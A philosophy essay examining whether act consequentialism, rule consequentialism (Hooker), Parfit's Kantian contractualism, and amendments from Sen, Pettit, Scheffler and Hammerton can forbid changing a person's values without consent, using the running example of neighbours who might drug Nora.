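Tucker hopes that his theory will not demand too much. On his theory, a motive is an option for us only if we can bring it about through mental states that we control directly, such as imagining and reflecting. A girl who doesn't want to share her sweets may come to want to by imagining how her friend feels, but few of us could replace all our affections with a desire to maximise the good, so the theory would not demand this of most of us. That limit depends on what we are able to do to ourselves. If a pill could replace a person's affections overnight, deciding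 to swallow it would bring many more motives within her control, and the theory would demand much more of her.

These answers differ on how to judge what Jack does once he has the sightseeing motive, but all are compatible with that motive being the better one.

### Useful desires and fitting ones

Jack's enthusiasm is at least harmless. Chappell describes a demon who will torture a population of innocent people unless a certain utilitarian comes to desire their suffering for its own sake. A sophisticated utilitarian would acquire the desire, and the people would be spared. The desire is extremely useful, but something is still badly wrong with it.

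Chappell explains what is wrong by distinguishing useful attitudes from fitting ones. It is fitting to desire what is desirable, just as it is fitting to admire what is admirable. If welfare is good, it is fitting to want people to fare well and unfitting to want them to suffer, even when wanting them to suffer saves them. The same distinction applies to beliefs. If somebody offered you a million pounds to believe that the earth is flat, you would have a reason to get yourself to believe it, but no more evidence than before.

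The distinction also makes do-gooders less alarming. Chappell argues that a utilitarian with fitting attitudes would want people to fare well and would rely on good habits to help them, much as people do at Hare's intuitive level. She would pull a drowning child out of a pond without calculating. Much of the harm in a world of do-gooders would come from calculating badly, and better habits could prevent it without changing what the do-gooders care about. But those habits would not turn a do-gooder into a mother like Clare, since utilitarianism is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is fitting to care more about one's own child than about two strangers.

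Tucker doubts that fittingness matters morally. If the demon had demanded that we kill someone, we would not need a special concept to explain why this was horrible even though it was right, because the killing would be a great evil that prevented a greater one. Likewise, a person who wants others to suffer may ruin her friendships and lose the ability to enjoy anyone else's happiness. On Tucker's view, she would also be seeing the world falsely, because to desire something is to see it as good.

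Consequentialists can know what to do about the demon without settling this dispute. Chappell agrees that they should acquire the desire, because they should care more about preventing torture than about the quality of their own characters. We can use the concept of fittingness to describe what the utilitarian has lost, but it doesn't give her a reason to refuse.

Act consequentialism therefore exempts no value from revision. For any value a person has, including her concern for welfare, there is a possible case in which losing it would have the best outcome, and then she ought to lose it. Even the mechanism that regulates a sophisticated agent's desires is open to revision. In another of Parfit's examples, some people have made it obvious that they will always carry out their threats, whatever happens to them. Chappell points out that Sophie would be an easy victim. If one of these people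 straps a bomb to his chest and gives her an order, her mechanism will make her obey, because defying him would be disastrous. She would be safer if she were known to ignore all threats, but for that she would have to lose the mechanism. A utilitarian who always pays ransoms to save lives may be vulnerable to kidnappers in the same way.

Venkatesh notes that any plausible moral theory will be self-effacing if Satan threatens to cause enough suffering unless people give it up. But act consequentialism requires us to change our values whenever that would increase total welfare even slightly. A theory that gave some independent weight to keeping our deepest commitments could require us to give them up to prevent a catastrophe, yet let us refuse to do so for a small gain.

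### Changing back

Suppose the demon is satisfied and goes away forever, but the woman who saved all those people still wants them to suffer. Does she have a reason to change her values back?

According to act consequentialism, a consequentialist who has changed her values ought to change them back if this would now have the best outcome. The theory applies to her whether or not she still believes it, just as it applies to people who have never heard of it. Even if she was right to acquire a desire, it is not necessarily right to keep it or act on it. Parfit imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him completely irrational, so that a robber who is threatening his children can see that threats are useless. Taking the drug is rational. But under its influence he beats his children because he loves them, and this does nothing to deter the robber. If he had an antidote, he ought to wait until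 the robber had gone and then take it immediately.

He might not take it, however. An agent like Sophie, whose mechanism still works, would change back when her circumstances changed. The woman who met the demon may have no such mechanism, and if she now sees suffering as good, she won't regard her new desire as a problem. If people have reason to do only what would serve some desire of theirs, she may have no reason to change back, even though she would have had one before. If reasons do not depend on desires, she has a very strong reason to change back but does not care about it.

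A careful consequentialist would therefore think about this in advance. Suppose that acquiring the desire prevents suffering worth 100 units but reduces welfare by 3 units for every year she has it. If she can get rid of it after a year, the change is worth 97. If she will have it for forty years, the change is worth −20, and she ought not to make it. She could improve her odds of losing the desire early by leaving an antidote with a friend. When the friend arrives with it, she will probably say that she likes her new values and does not want to lose them, and an act consequentialist would have to tell the friend to give her the antidote anyway.

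## Does rule consequentialism forbid it?

A rule consequentialist would decide about the antidote by asking whether the best code of rules lets people give such drugs to someone who refuses them, not by predicting what will happen if the friend administers it. This could protect people's values much better, since the best code might forbid changing them even though breaking that rule would sometimes raise total welfare.

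### Hooker's formula

The best-known version of the theory comes from Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Driver (2002), in a review with the same title, quotes his formula, which amounts to this:

1. An act is wrong if and only if a certain code of rules forbids it.
2. It is the code "whose internalization by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere in each new generation" has the greatest expected value. Value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off.
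3. The calculation includes all the costs of getting people to internalise the code.
4. If several codes tie for first place, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts are wrong.

Hooker also requires rules that would do good if everyone knew about them. He gives priority to the worst off, but someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare can drop this priority and keep the rest of his formula. Unlike Hare's two levels, the formula is a test of whether an act is wrong, not only a guide to making decisions.

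### Teaching a code changes people's values

Someone who internalises a rule against lying comes to care about not lying, and would feel guilty even about a lie that nobody will ever discover. Hooker's test therefore compares the results of giving different values to nearly everyone, and most of the recipients are children who cannot consent. So the theory can hardly condemn every change of values made without consent, because a code that did so would forbid parents to teach that code to their children.

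The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) shows how the burden of teaching can decide between two moral codes. Once people have accepted them, the simple Code A has an expected value of n, and the more complicated and demanding Code B has an expected value of n + 5. But getting people to internalise A reduces value by 1 and getting them to internalise B reduces it by 7, so A has the higher net value, n − 1 against n − 2. Every extra rule takes effort to learn. Children start out caring mostly about themselves and a few others, so it is especially hard to teach them to make large sacrifices for strangers. Since Sidgwick, many utilitarians have also assumed that people can care passionately about a few others or weakly about everyone, but not passionately about everyone. If so, a code that made children completely impartial would leave them with only weak concerns.

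These costs help to protect ordinary attachments, but they would protect them less if teaching became easier. Suppose a harmless treatment in infancy reduced the cost of internalising Code B, the more demanding code, from 7 to 2. B would then be worth n + 3 and would be the better code. Hooker sets this possibility aside in a footnote, reproduced in *Hooker's Consequentialism and the Depth of Moral Experience* (2009), where he assumes that nobody changes new generations genetically and adds that the best codes will probably be different if someone does. The assumption is reasonable if we want rules for human beings as they are. But a code for today's children might need a rule about genetic engineering, and permitting it could make a better code easier for their grandchildren to learn.

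The formula considers only new generations, children who have not yet learned any moral code, so that the difficulty of changing adults' minds does not affect which code comes out best. Suppose a society has brought up its members to believe that women should be subservient to men. Changing their minds would be slow and painful. If we counted that difficulty, a sexist code might beat a fairer one merely because people already accepted it. The difficulty would also vary from place to place. In the 1960s, it would have been harder to teach a non-racist code to adults in Mississippi than to adults in Michigan, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the theory should endorse the same code for both.

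This clause leaves out the cost of converting Nora's generation to a new code, but harm to people who already have values still counts. If the code let people drug their neighbours, the children who learned it would grow up among neighbours who might drug them, and whatever they lost as a result would count against the code. The code is also the standard for judging acts, including the act of imposing a code on somebody, so the theory doesn't require anyone to impose the best code on adults by whatever means work.

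It is unclear who does the teaching. If the teachers have already internalised the ideal code, somebody must have taught it to them. If they haven't, they will have to teach rules that conflict with their own, and that conflict has bad effects of the kind the clause was supposed to exclude.

### Would the best code ban it?

A ban on changing people's values cannot cover bringing up children, so the most plausible version forbids changing a competent adult's values without their consent. It would allow open persuasion.

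One argument for the ban is that it would spare people the fear of being drugged, even if nobody was ever tempted to drug them. A permission would also be easy to abuse. A man who wants his wife to be more docile, for example, will soon convince himself that she would be happier that way. The ban is also short, so it would be easy to teach.

However, some people would benefit greatly from changes they refuse. An addict, for example, may want only the drug that is killing him. Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, argues that no objection to improving people genetically is strong enough to rule it out in principle. He thinks we should debate it as we debate nuclear power, weighing large possible benefits against the risk of great disasters. A rule consequentialist can accept this method and still support a ban if the risks of permission turn out to outweigh its benefits.

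Concern for autonomy can also support permissive rules. *Utilitarianism, and the Genetic Welfare of Future Generations* suggests that people will be happier if the state has to prove powerful interests before it forbids a genetic therapy, because such a ban reduces parents' control over their bodies and reproduction. That rule protects parents who want to alter their future children, though the children have no say. The paper allows that there may be good reasons to stop parents from harming their children, and gives the hypothetical example of a sect that would engineer its children to feel constant pain so that they would not forget the Lord.

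We can use invented figures to compare the codes. Suppose a permission would lead to 100 good uses, each adding 10 units of welfare, and 30 misuses, each removing 50 units. The ban would prevent both the good uses and the misuses. A licensing rule, under which a court must approve each case, would keep 60 of the good uses and allow 4 of the misuses, and the hearings would reduce welfare by 50 units in total.

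| Code | Good uses | Misuses | Hearings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission, 30 misuses | 1,000 | −1,500 | 0 | −500 |
| Permission, 10 misuses | 1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 |
| Licensing | 600 | −200 | −50 | 350 |

If there would be 30 misuses, the ban beats the permission by 500. It would then be wrong to change people's values without their consent, even in the 100 cases where this would do good, so the islanders could not defend themselves by showing that the better drug suits Nora. With only 10 misuses, the permission wins by 500, and with 20 the two codes are equal. Licensing beats the ban on these figures, and many societies already have something like it for compulsory psychiatric treatment, so the best code may well contain neither a complete ban nor a general permission.

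Hooker's priority for the worst off could make a difference. If the victims of misuse were badly off and their losses counted double, the weighted loss from 10 misuses would be 1,000 units, and the permission would tie with the ban. Conventional morality, which breaks the tie, would presumably favour the ban. But with 9 misuses the permission would win by 100 units, so the tie-break offers little protection.

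Many philosophers object that rule consequentialism makes moral rules depend on the wrong facts. Nora would say that it is wrong for the islanders to drug her because what she cares about is up to her. According to the theory, it is wrong because permitting it would lead to 30 misuses rather than 10, most of them involving people she has never met. A rule consequentialist can answer that people have always abused this sort of power and are unlikely to stop. That may be true, but better inspectors or a reliable antidote could reduce the number of misuses without affecting Nora's reason for objecting.

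### People who do not accept the code

Hooker's formula refers to an overwhelming majority because no moral education works on everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that 90% is a defensible figure. If everyone accepted the code and always obeyed it, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and do no good, so the ideal code would omit them and be useless for dealing with murderers.

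Partial compliance weakens the case for the ban. Some people will misuse these drugs whatever the code says. If they would be responsible for 12 of the 30 misuses, the permission adds only 18, which reduce welfare by 900 units, and it beats the ban by 100. The argument for the ban therefore depends on how many people would obey a ban but abuse a permission. The philosopher Holly Smith pointed out that we cannot compare codes until we know what the remaining 10% are like, for example whether they accept slightly different rules or none. Some rule consequentialists avoid choosing a percentage by asking which code it would be best to teach to everyone, but they still have to estimate how many pupils would turn out badly.

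The code also needs rules for people who reject it, and one option is to change their values. Suppose a man who keeps attacking strangers could either spend twenty years in prison or receive a safe treatment that removed his desire to hurt anyone. A code that let courts impose the treatment might be better for him and for the strangers. However, some people reject a code because it is mistaken. If courts could treat them too, a society would lose the people most likely to notice what was wrong with its rules. Hooker's calculation would include this loss, but it might not outweigh the benefits of fewer attacks.

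### Preventing disasters

Critics have long accused rule consequentialists of rule worship, because they would seemingly keep a rule even when the result was obviously disastrous. Rule consequentialists reply that the best code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. On this view, the islanders may not drug Nora to gain 7 units of welfare, but perhaps they may if hundreds of people will otherwise die in an epidemic.

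It is hard to say what counts as a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the answer may depend on whether preventing the disaster requires a lie, a theft or physical harm to an innocent person. Drugging Nora's food deceives her and interferes with her body, so the threshold should presumably be high. Small risks are harder to classify, as with the earlier example of a programme that makes a global catastrophe very slightly less likely. If that counts as preventing a disaster, anyone who wants to change a whole population's values can claim to be doing the same. If it does not, the code forbids a programme that would save 8,000 lives in expectation.

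Hooker's publicity requirement limits the exception. A rule that only officials knew about could not justify Crutchfield's secret programme. Everyone would have to know that the authorities might secretly alter them in an emergency, and the fear this caused would count against the rule. But people can accept a public rule that permits secrecy in particular cases, as they do with undercover police, so the requirement doesn't exclude covert treatment altogether.

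Driver doubts that the disaster rule fits with Hooker's claim that his theory is not too demanding. In her example, Molly could prevent hundreds of children from going blind by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam, which sounds like preventing a disaster. Yet Hooker thinks people need only make sacrifices that are significant when added up over their lives, and need not give up all their other projects and relationships, because a more demanding rule would be too burdensome to teach. Driver thinks this leaves a rather wide escape clause.

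If Nora doesn't have to give up painting to work in the clinic, it would be strange to let her neighbours remove her love of painting so that she will. But Hooker spares Molly because it is hard to teach people to make great sacrifices willingly, and that reason doesn't apply to the drug. The islanders can drug Nora's food without teaching her anything. The code can therefore protect her only through a separate rule against tampering, which the disaster rule can override.

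Woodard argues that some rules in the code specify reasons and others have different functions. On his account, the disaster rule determines when the reason to prevent harm is strong enough to override opposing reasons. If the islanders drugged Nora during an epidemic, her refusal would still be a reason against doing so, which may explain why they would owe her an antidote afterwards.

### Does the theory collapse?

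If the code makes an exception for disasters, we can ask why it should not make others. A rule that forbade changing people's values except when this would raise total welfare seems to do more good than a plain ban. If we amend every rule in the same way, rule consequentialism will require exactly what act consequentialism requires, and we might as well adopt act consequentialism, which is simpler.

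Hooker replies that we should compare what would happen if people internalised different rules, not what would happen if they followed them perfectly. Driver quotes his argument that if people had only the rule "Maximize the good", everyone would eventually realise this and stop trusting one another. Trust would also suffer if people's rules were full of qualifications. In the earlier comparison, the man who wants a docile wife would be sure that the new exception applied to her, so adding it to the ban would bring back many of the 30 misuses.

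This reply works for people who are biased and sometimes mistaken. Mulgan, in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity*, interprets the features of rule consequentialism as departures from an act-consequentialist ideal, each motivated by human limits and fallibility. If he is right, the protection weakens as people become less fallible. A population that never misused the exception would gain all 1,000 units from the good uses, and its best code would allow those uses. A treatment that made people less biased would therefore weaken the case for a rule against giving them further treatments without their consent.

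When rule consequentialism does not collapse into act consequentialism, it forbids some acts that would do more good than any alternative. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes the charge that this is "rather arbitrary", since the rules are correct only because of the good they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the theory claims only that consequences determine which rules are best and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim implies that we should always maximise the good, and someone who accepts the theory may care most about acting in impartially defensible ways.

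The answer makes the theory consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who became a consequentialist because she cared about welfare. If everyone on the island, including Nora, would benefit from the better drug, and nobody elsewhere would hear of it, using it would not undermine anyone's trust. A rule consequentialist can still say that the best public code forbids using the drug, but not that anyone is better off because the islanders obey.

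### Parfit's Kantian version

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that Kantians and rule consequentialists should accept the same rules. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, explains his revision of Kant, according to which everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. This seems to give Nora a veto over any principle that allows her neighbours to change her. Parfit's argument, however, leaves her without one:

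1. What people can rationally will depends on their reasons. These may concern their own good, the good of those close to them, or everyone's good. They may not include an act's being wrong, because the principles are supposed to tell us which acts are wrong.
2. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to will the acceptance of the "optimific" principles, which are those whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
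3. Nobody's personal reasons outweigh these, because a principle that everyone accepts, everywhere and always, affects an enormous number of people.
4. No other principles are ones that everyone has sufficient reason to will.

Parfit concluded that we all ought to follow the optimific principles (quoted in Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit*). Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* illustrates the third step with one person stranded on a rock near you and five on a rock further away. The one person would survive if everyone saved whoever is nearest. But he could not rationally will that principle, because so many more people would survive if everyone saved the larger group. In the same way, Nora's love of painting could not outweigh the benefits to everyone of a principle that permitted the drug. If Parfit's argument succeeds, his theory protects her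 values only when rule consequentialism does.

Parfit's argument may not succeed. Suikkanen thinks the most difficult case for Parfit is one where you can save five people only by making someone fall in front of a runaway train. The optimific principles seem to require this, yet it is hard to believe that everyone could rationally will that people act on them. Portmore (2015) argues in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* that we don't always have sufficient reason to do what rule consequentialism requires.

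Parfit's earlier work on personal identity gives Nora a further reason to resist. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, and Suikkanen notes that the connections include values. A drug that replaced many of her values would therefore take away some of what matters in her survival. But Parfit also thought this view makes the boundaries between people less important, and so makes it easier to justify one person's loss by other people's gains.

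A related principle from Parfit's (2002) Tanner Lectures, *What We Could Rationally Will*, looks more promising. It holds that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent. Parfit did not think that a person's actual refusal always makes the treatment wrong. Suppose you and a stranger called Black are trapped after an earthquake, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. On his view, they may save Black even if you object, because you could rationally accept losing a leg to save her, whereas she could not rationally accept dying to save your leg.

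On Parfit's view, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, not from our desires, so the islanders cannot justify the drug merely by making Nora want it. But if the drug would make everyone better off, she may have sufficient reason to agree to it now, even though she refuses. Parfit's revised principle is stricter and requires that she could rationally have given unconditional consent in advance, meaning consent she could not later withdraw. Before anaesthetics, patients could rationally give such consent to painful surgery, because they knew that pain would distort their judgement. Parfit thought people could seldom rationally give it to sex, because whether they consent at the time greatly affects the nature of the act.

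Nora might say that her values are more like sex than surgery in this respect, because a devotion to medicine that her neighbours force on her differs from one she develops herself. If that is right, Parfit's principle protects her painting quite well. It would protect a man's craving for cigarettes less, because he could rationally authorise a doctor to remove it however much he protested at the time.

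## Can consequentialism be amended to protect an agent's values?

Parfit's consent principle protects Nora's painting because it does not depend on how good the outcome would be. A consequentialist who wants to protect it has fewer options. She can change which outcomes count as good, or how much good people have to do. To succeed fully, an amendment must forbid the islanders to drug Nora in every possible case, while still making acts right or wrong only because of how good their outcomes are.

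One case is especially useful for testing amendments. A gang on the next island is about to rewrite five fishermen's values without their consent, and will leave them alone only if Nora's neighbours secretly rewrite hers.

### Autonomy as one of the goods

The simplest amendment is to give up welfarism and count autonomy as a good in itself. Suppose again that rewriting someone without her consent is as bad as a loss of 8 units of welfare, which was enough to make persuasion beat the better drug. The gang's plan is then also 40 units worse. If the islanders refuse to drug Nora, they avoid a loss of 8 but allow a loss of 40, so the theory requires them to drug her. Raising the figure from 8 to 8,000 does not help, because the gang's plan becomes worse in the same proportion.

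How we measure autonomy also matters. *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) describes theories that replace welfare with what Sen calls capability, the range of lives a person is able to choose. A capability consequentialist would maximise an index of everyone's capabilities, perhaps with extra weight for those who have least. (Sen rejects this view because he thinks other things matter too.) The drug may not reduce Nora's capability at all. She still has her brushes and could paint all week if she wanted to. Her neighbours, who are healthier, can do more than before. So anyone who objects to the drug on grounds of autonomy has to consider how Nora came to have her desires, as well as what she is able to do.

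### How the outcome came about

Sen argued in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000) that consequentialists can take into account how a result comes about. As Qizilbash explains, Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome of a choice, which is the final result alone, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the actions and processes that led to it. A candidate who wants to win an election fairly cares about the comprehensive outcome, so getting the same number of votes by cheating would not give her what she wants.

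Qizilbash adapts an example of Sen's about life expectancy. Without discrimination, a woman can expect to live to 77 and a man to 71. Discriminating against her would bring both to 74. The total is 148 years either way, so someone who cared only about capabilities, and wanted them to be fairly equal, would choose discrimination. Someone who also cared about the process might not.

This amendment improves on welfarism. If an honest argument and a secret drug would leave everyone on the island equally well off, a consequentialist can now say that the argument has the better outcome, because the drug's outcome includes a deception. Some economists would no longer call her a consequentialist. Kotaro Suzumura, for example, classed Sen's approach as non-consequentialist because it gives weight to freedom of choice as well as to results. But this dispute is mostly about terminology, since she still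 determines what she may do by ranking outcomes.

For the same reason, the amendment does not help with the gang. The comprehensive outcome of refusing to drug Nora contains five deceptions, and that of drugging her contains one.

Sen also thinks that some goods cannot be compared. He suggests that a choice can be rational as long as no available alternative is better, even if it isn't at least as good as every alternative. If Nora's consent cannot be compared with her neighbours' health, then neither drugging her nor leaving her alone is the better option. A consequentialist who adopts Sen's condition as her test of right action would therefore permit the islanders to do either.

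### Pettit on respect

Pettit makes a more ambitious proposal, that the consequences of an act include what the agent's disposition adds to it. Suppose a colleague helps you move into a flat. You get help with the boxes even if she is just trying to win your favour, but if she is your friend, you also get her friendship, because she would have helped you even if it had been inconvenient or you had been less charming that day. Pettit compares this to an air-conditioning system, which keeps a room at a certain temperature and would also have done so in different weather.

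Pettit calls the help an actualist good and the friendship a modal good, meaning a good that depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances. Respect is another modal good. To respect you, I must let you make your own decisions across a very wide range of circumstances, including many in which I would benefit from interfering. I must also do this for the right reason, which according to Pettit (2023) in *A Morality Fit for Humans* is that you are a distinct, autonomous person. If I let you decide only because it will improve the world, I do not respect you, even though you may get the same freedom from me today.

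Unlike the other amendments, this one explains what Nora lacks if her neighbours have never touched her food but would drug it as soon as the chance of failure fell below one in four. They treat her impeccably, yet she does not have their respect. She lacks it even if she never finds out what they would do. Pettit points out that if you discover years later that someone was acting out of friendship, you learn about a good you already had. The theory is still consequentialist, because respect is a good that anyone can value from a neutral point of view, and the right option is the one that best promotes such goods.

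Pettit also has an answer to cases like the gang's. He asks how his own disrespect could make other people respectful, rather than just make them act as if they were. If the islanders drug Nora, the gang will leave the fishermen alone, but it will not respect them, since it would have rewritten their values if the islanders had refused. Drugging Nora therefore reduces the respect shown to her without producing respect for anyone else.

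That seems correct, but the fishermen have more at stake than respect. Let r be how bad it is for someone to lose respect, and w how bad it is to have one's values rewritten, apart from the disrespect involved. If the islanders refuse, the loss is 5r + 5w. If they drug Nora, it is 6r + w. So drugging her is better whenever r is less than 4w. If the gang threatens n people, drugging her is better whenever

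r < (n − 1)w

However valuable respect is, as long as its value is finite, this will be true if the gang threatens enough people.

The power to change values also makes Pettit's question easier to answer. Suppose a foreman bullies five workers, and a drug would make him sincerely respect them for the rest of his life. Secretly giving him the drug would disrespect one man but give five people exactly the good that Pettit describes. That good depends on the foreman being disposed to respect them, and Pettit's account does not require that he acquired the disposition honestly. A consequentialist who values respect could therefore have a new reason to change people without their consent.

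Pettit wants people to act on a respectful disposition but stay on standby, ready to think about consequences when a "red flag" goes up. For example, a friend may ask for help moving a dead body, or a parent we respect may be about to abuse a child. It is unclear what should count as a red flag on the island. If any increase in the overall good is enough, the neighbours will let Nora decide only when this has the best results, and that is not respect. If only grave harm is enough, they will leave her alone even when drugging her would do somewhat more good. Her painting is then fairly safe, but unless the value of the respect itself makes up for the lost good, her neighbours are doing wrong by Pettit's own standard, much as Clare does when she helps her child instead of the stranger.

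The theory therefore favours neighbours with a stable disposition to let people make their own decisions. This is usually good for Nora's values, but it is not the same as protecting them. Other stable dispositions provide modal goods too. A sister whose love is so robust that she would do anything to free Nora from a ruinous obsession also gives her something valuable, and that love may conflict with respect for Nora's decisions. Moreover, once the drug had worked, the neighbours could go back to respecting all of Nora's decisions, which would now be about medicine.

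Pettit thinks that maximising people's enjoyment of equal respect would wrong individuals "only in the most perverse and fanciful circumstances". He may well be right, but those circumstances are still possible, so a ban has to cover them.

### Putting autonomy first

We could instead give autonomy absolute priority. Outcomes with fewer rewritings of agents' values would always be better, and welfare would only break ties. The islanders could then never drug Nora for their health, even if there were a million of them.

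They would still have to drug her to satisfy the gang, because one rewriting is fewer than five. They would have to do so even with the original drug, which makes her exhausted and ill, because her welfare could no longer count against drugging her.

The priority rule also works badly when people are uncertain. Suppose a town can build one of two hospitals. The first would save a thousand lives a year. The second would save nobody, but its pharmacists are slightly more trustworthy, so the chance that one of them will secretly change a patient's values is lower by one in a billion. If autonomy has absolute priority, the town must build the second hospital. Almost every large decision affects, at least slightly, the chance that somebody will violate somebody's autonomy. Welfare would therefore hardly ever matter, because it counts only when the options are exactly tied on autonomy.

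Perhaps we should ignore risks below one in a million, but the verdict would then depend on whether officials consider their decisions one at a time or all together. Suppose a government makes a million independent decisions, each with a one in two million chance of leading to a rewriting. If it considers them one at a time, it will ignore every risk, although the chance that at least one person will be rewritten is about 39%. If it considers them together, the risk is large enough to count, and again outweighs any amount of welfare.

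### Requiring less

Satisficing consequentialism requires only that an act produce enough good. If a total of 40 is enough, the neighbours may persuade Nora and do nothing more. But they may also use the better drug, because its total of 47 is enough too.

Satisficing can even protect her less than maximising does. Suppose persuasion would produce 42 and a drug only 41. An act consequentialist must forbid the drug because persuasion is better, but a satisficer who sets the standard at 40 permits it. It also seems odd to settle for less when more is available at no extra trouble. Pettit thinks this is irrational unless it is an indirect way of maximising, as when searching further would take more effort than it was worth.

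Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, describes a better-motivated way to require less, which he calls an agent-centred prerogative. It allows people to give their own projects more weight than these have from an impartial point of view. Suppose everyone may multiply their own gains and losses by five. If the neighbours openly offer Nora the original drug and she takes it, she would lose 3 units compared with persuasion and they would gain 6 between them. She may count her loss as 15, which outweighs their 6, so she may refuse. This answers much of Williams's complaint about integrity, since the theory no longer requires her to give up her painting whenever others would gain slightly more.

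But the prerogative limits only what Nora must do, not what others may do to her, and it may even permit them to harm her when act consequentialism would not. Suppose her neighbour Tom could gain 2 units by drugging her, but she would lose 3 and no one else would be affected. Act consequentialism forbids this because total welfare would fall. The prerogative lets Tom count his gain as 10, so he may drug her. To forbid this, the theory needs a separate restriction on harming people for one's own benefit. Scheffler argued for the prerogative in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, but he could not find a convincing rationale for restrictions that hold even when breaking them would prevent more violations.

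### Giving one's own violations more weight

Some philosophers think that a consequentialist can have such restrictions if outcomes do not have the same ranking for everyone. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, explains how this works. Each agent must still bring about the best outcome available. But an outcome in which Tom drugs Nora is worse relative to Tom than one in which the gang rewrites five fishermen, so Tom must refuse. If his own violations are worse relative to him than any number of other people's, and than any loss of welfare, then neither threats nor benefits can justify the drug. (The problem about tiny risks then returns, though only for risks that Tom himself will violate someone's autonomy.)

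A complete ban also requires the ranking to be relative to times. Suppose Tom knows that unless he drugs Nora today, he will give in to temptation next week and drug five people. If he aims to commit as few violations as possible in his life, he should drug her. To forbid this, the theory has to make today's violation especially bad relative to Tom today. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, calls such rules moment-relative.

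The drawback is that people no longer share an aim. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*, an agent-neutral theory can be defined as one that prescribes only common aims. Utilitarianism gives everyone the aim that total welfare be as great as possible. The new theory gives Tom the aim that Tom not drug people, and gives each of his neighbours a different aim.

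Hammerton discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau that shows how this can go wrong. Charlie and Debbie both want to kill, and each will kill three children unless something weakens the desire. Each has a dose of a drug that would prevent one killing if its owner took it, or two if its owner gave it to the other. The number of children that each would kill is as follows:

| | Charlie treats himself | Charlie treats Debbie |
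|---|---|---|
| Debbie treats herself | Debbie 2, Charlie 2 | Debbie 0, Charlie 3 |
| Debbie treats Charlie | Debbie 3, Charlie 0 | Debbie 1, Charlie 1 |

Whatever Charlie does, Debbie will kill one fewer child if she treats herself instead of him, and the same is true of Charlie. So if each must minimise their own killings, they will treat themselves and kill two children each, when they could have killed one each by treating each other. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, argued that theories which give people different aims can defeat themselves in this way, while act consequentialism cannot. Act consequentialism requires Charlie and Debbie to treat each other.

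Hammerton adapts a solution of Parfit's. The theory can rank the outcome in which both people cooperate highest, relative to each of them, and can require people to cooperate when enough others will. This saves a child of each of them. Hammerton answers the possible objection that this is a patch for one awkward kind of case by saying that a theory designed to fit common-sense morality already needs a complicated ranking.

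It is harder to say what everyone else should hope for. A woman watching from the beach will not violate anyone's autonomy, whatever Tom does. Relative to her, five rewritings are presumably worse than one, so she should hope that Tom breaks the rule. The essay *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* compares urging others to pursue their own agent-relative goals to an egoist encouraging others to be more selfish. Someone might reply that the woman should also prefer that Tom leave Nora alone, but we couldn't explain that preference by saying that the violation would be her own, since it would be Tom's.

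Pettit would not call this theory consequentialist, because he thinks consequentialism gives all agents the same aim. Others use the word for any theory on which the right depends on the good. A better reason not to call the theory consequentialist is that it seems to explain the badness of the outcome by the wrongness of the act, rather than the reverse. On this theory, Tom's drugging Nora is much worse relative to Tom than five druggings by a gang, and the natural explanation is that it would be wrong for him to do it.

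### Adding a constraint

A simpler option is to forbid rewriting a competent adult's values without consent, even when doing so would have the better outcome. The theory could still require people to do as much good as they can in other ways. But it would no longer be consequentialist, and it must still answer Scheffler's question. If rewriting people's values is so objectionable, how can it be wrong to do it once when that is the only way to prevent five equally objectionable rewritings?

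Scheffler traces the puzzle to an idea about rationality that most of us accept in other contexts. If a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose the first, other things being equal. The constraint against rewriting an agent's values seems to imply that such rewriting is bad, yet also to forbid us to minimise it.

Philippa Foot thought that the puzzle rested on a mistake. Benevolent people compare outcomes in some decisions, such as whether to rescue a small group or a large one. But justice limits what benevolence may do, and Foot argued that it makes no clear sense to say that an unjust act would lead to a better state of affairs. Scheffler replies that we do understand such claims. People often say that violating someone's rights would produce better results, and that this is why their choice is difficult. The puzzle also doesn't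 depend on comparing overall outcomes. We need only accept that it would be better for no rewritings to occur than for some to occur, and that fewer will occur if Tom drugs Nora.

A defender of the constraint might deny even that, and say that morality gives Tom no goal except to avoid committing violations himself. Scheffler answers that we then can't explain why Tom should leave Nora alone when drugging her would suit him. The explanation has to be that rewriting people's values is objectionable from a point of view wider than Tom's, and from that point of view it seems that doing it to five people must be worse than doing it to one.

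I think the most promising way to reply is to accept that rewriting an agent's values is objectionable in this sense, but deny that this is the whole reason for the constraint.

Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the ordinary view that each person is obliged not to violate others, even to prevent two similar violations by other people. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases this constraint on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. On a view of this kind, Tom owes it to Nora not to drug her, and helping the fishermen would not fulfil that obligation.

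Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel appeal instead to people's moral status. If Tom may rewrite Nora's values to save five others from having theirs rewritten, then everyone, including the five, is someone whose values others may rewrite when doing so would spare more people. Drugging Nora might reduce the number of rewritings, but it could not give anyone the status of a person whom it is wrong to treat this way. The fishermen may reply that they would rather have kept their values than had this status.

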